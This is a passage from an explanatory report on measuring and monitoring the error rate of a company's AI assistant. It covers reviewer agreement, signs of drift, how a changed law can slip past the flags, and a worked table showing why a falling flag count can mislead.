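The agreement rate between reviewers can look better than it is because some agreement happens by chance. Two reviewers who each marked a random 27% of answers as wrong would agree 61% of the time, so 70% agreement would be poor.

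All seven measures cover only answers that someone reviewed, so the company also needs to report the estimated recall, with its range. Lonkar separately recommends reporting the rate of critical errors among outputs that the system accepts without review. The random sample also provides this rate.

### What shifts the figures

A new model can change the number of flags without changing the number of errors. If it writes longer answers with more claims, more correct answers will be flagged wrongly, so flags increase and precision falls. If it makes subtler errors, the detector misses more of them and the number of flags can fall. Either way, the company needs to recheck the score's calibration.

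The company should chart each signal separately, because a bulk import of documents usually shows up in individual signals before it changes the total number of flags. If 20,000 files arrive with no register entries and the same recent date, more answers will rest on sources of unknown status, but fewer will trigger the age signal. These two changes may offset each other and leave the total almost unchanged.

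A change in the law may not trigger any flags. Suppose a new rule extends how long employers must keep payroll records, and nobody updates the register. The assistant repeats the old period, and the contradiction check doesn't flag it because it matches the old policy. Complaints may reveal the problem, but a random sample probably won't reveal it quickly. If 50 of 10,000 answers concern payroll records, a sample of 300 will contain one or two of them on average. The company should read extra answers on the subject around the date the law changes. Once the owner updates the register, contradiction flags on payroll records should rise sharply, and most of them should be correct.

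Lonkar distinguishes input drift, a change in what the system receives, from performance drift, a change in how well it works. Signs of input drift are a reason to sample more answers, but reviewers have to check answers to find out whether accuracy has fallen. Lonkar also recommends treating a change to the model, prompt, document processing or threshold as a new version of the whole system. The company should then start a new pool of samples, because the older results come from a system it no longer uses.

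A falling flag count is easily mistaken for progress. Suppose the company installs a new model and weekly flags drop from 695 to about 600. Two very different changes could explain it:

| | Before | Fewer errors | Errors harder to detect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 210 | 105 | 105 |
| Correct answers flagged | 485 | 493 | 485 |
| Total flags | 695 | 598 | 590 |
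| Precision | 30% | 18% | 18% |
| Missed errors | 90 | 45 | 195 |
| Recall | 70% | 70% | 35% |

The review log would look almost identical in the last two columns. A random sample of 1,200 unflagged answers would contain about six errors if the model had improved and about 25 if the detector had become worse. A sample of 300 would contain one or two errors in the first case and about six in the second, a difference that is suggestive but could mislead.

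The right adjustment depends on the scores of the missed errors. If most are just below the threshold, lowering it will catch them, provided reviewers have time for the extra answers. If most are very low, a lower threshold would flag thousands of correct answers before it reached the errors, so the company needs to add a new signal or put a missing document in the register. Either change needs to be tested on a fresh sample, because a rule adjusted to catch 12 known errors will naturally do well on those 12. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the selection rule is final before anyone looks at the results used to judge it.
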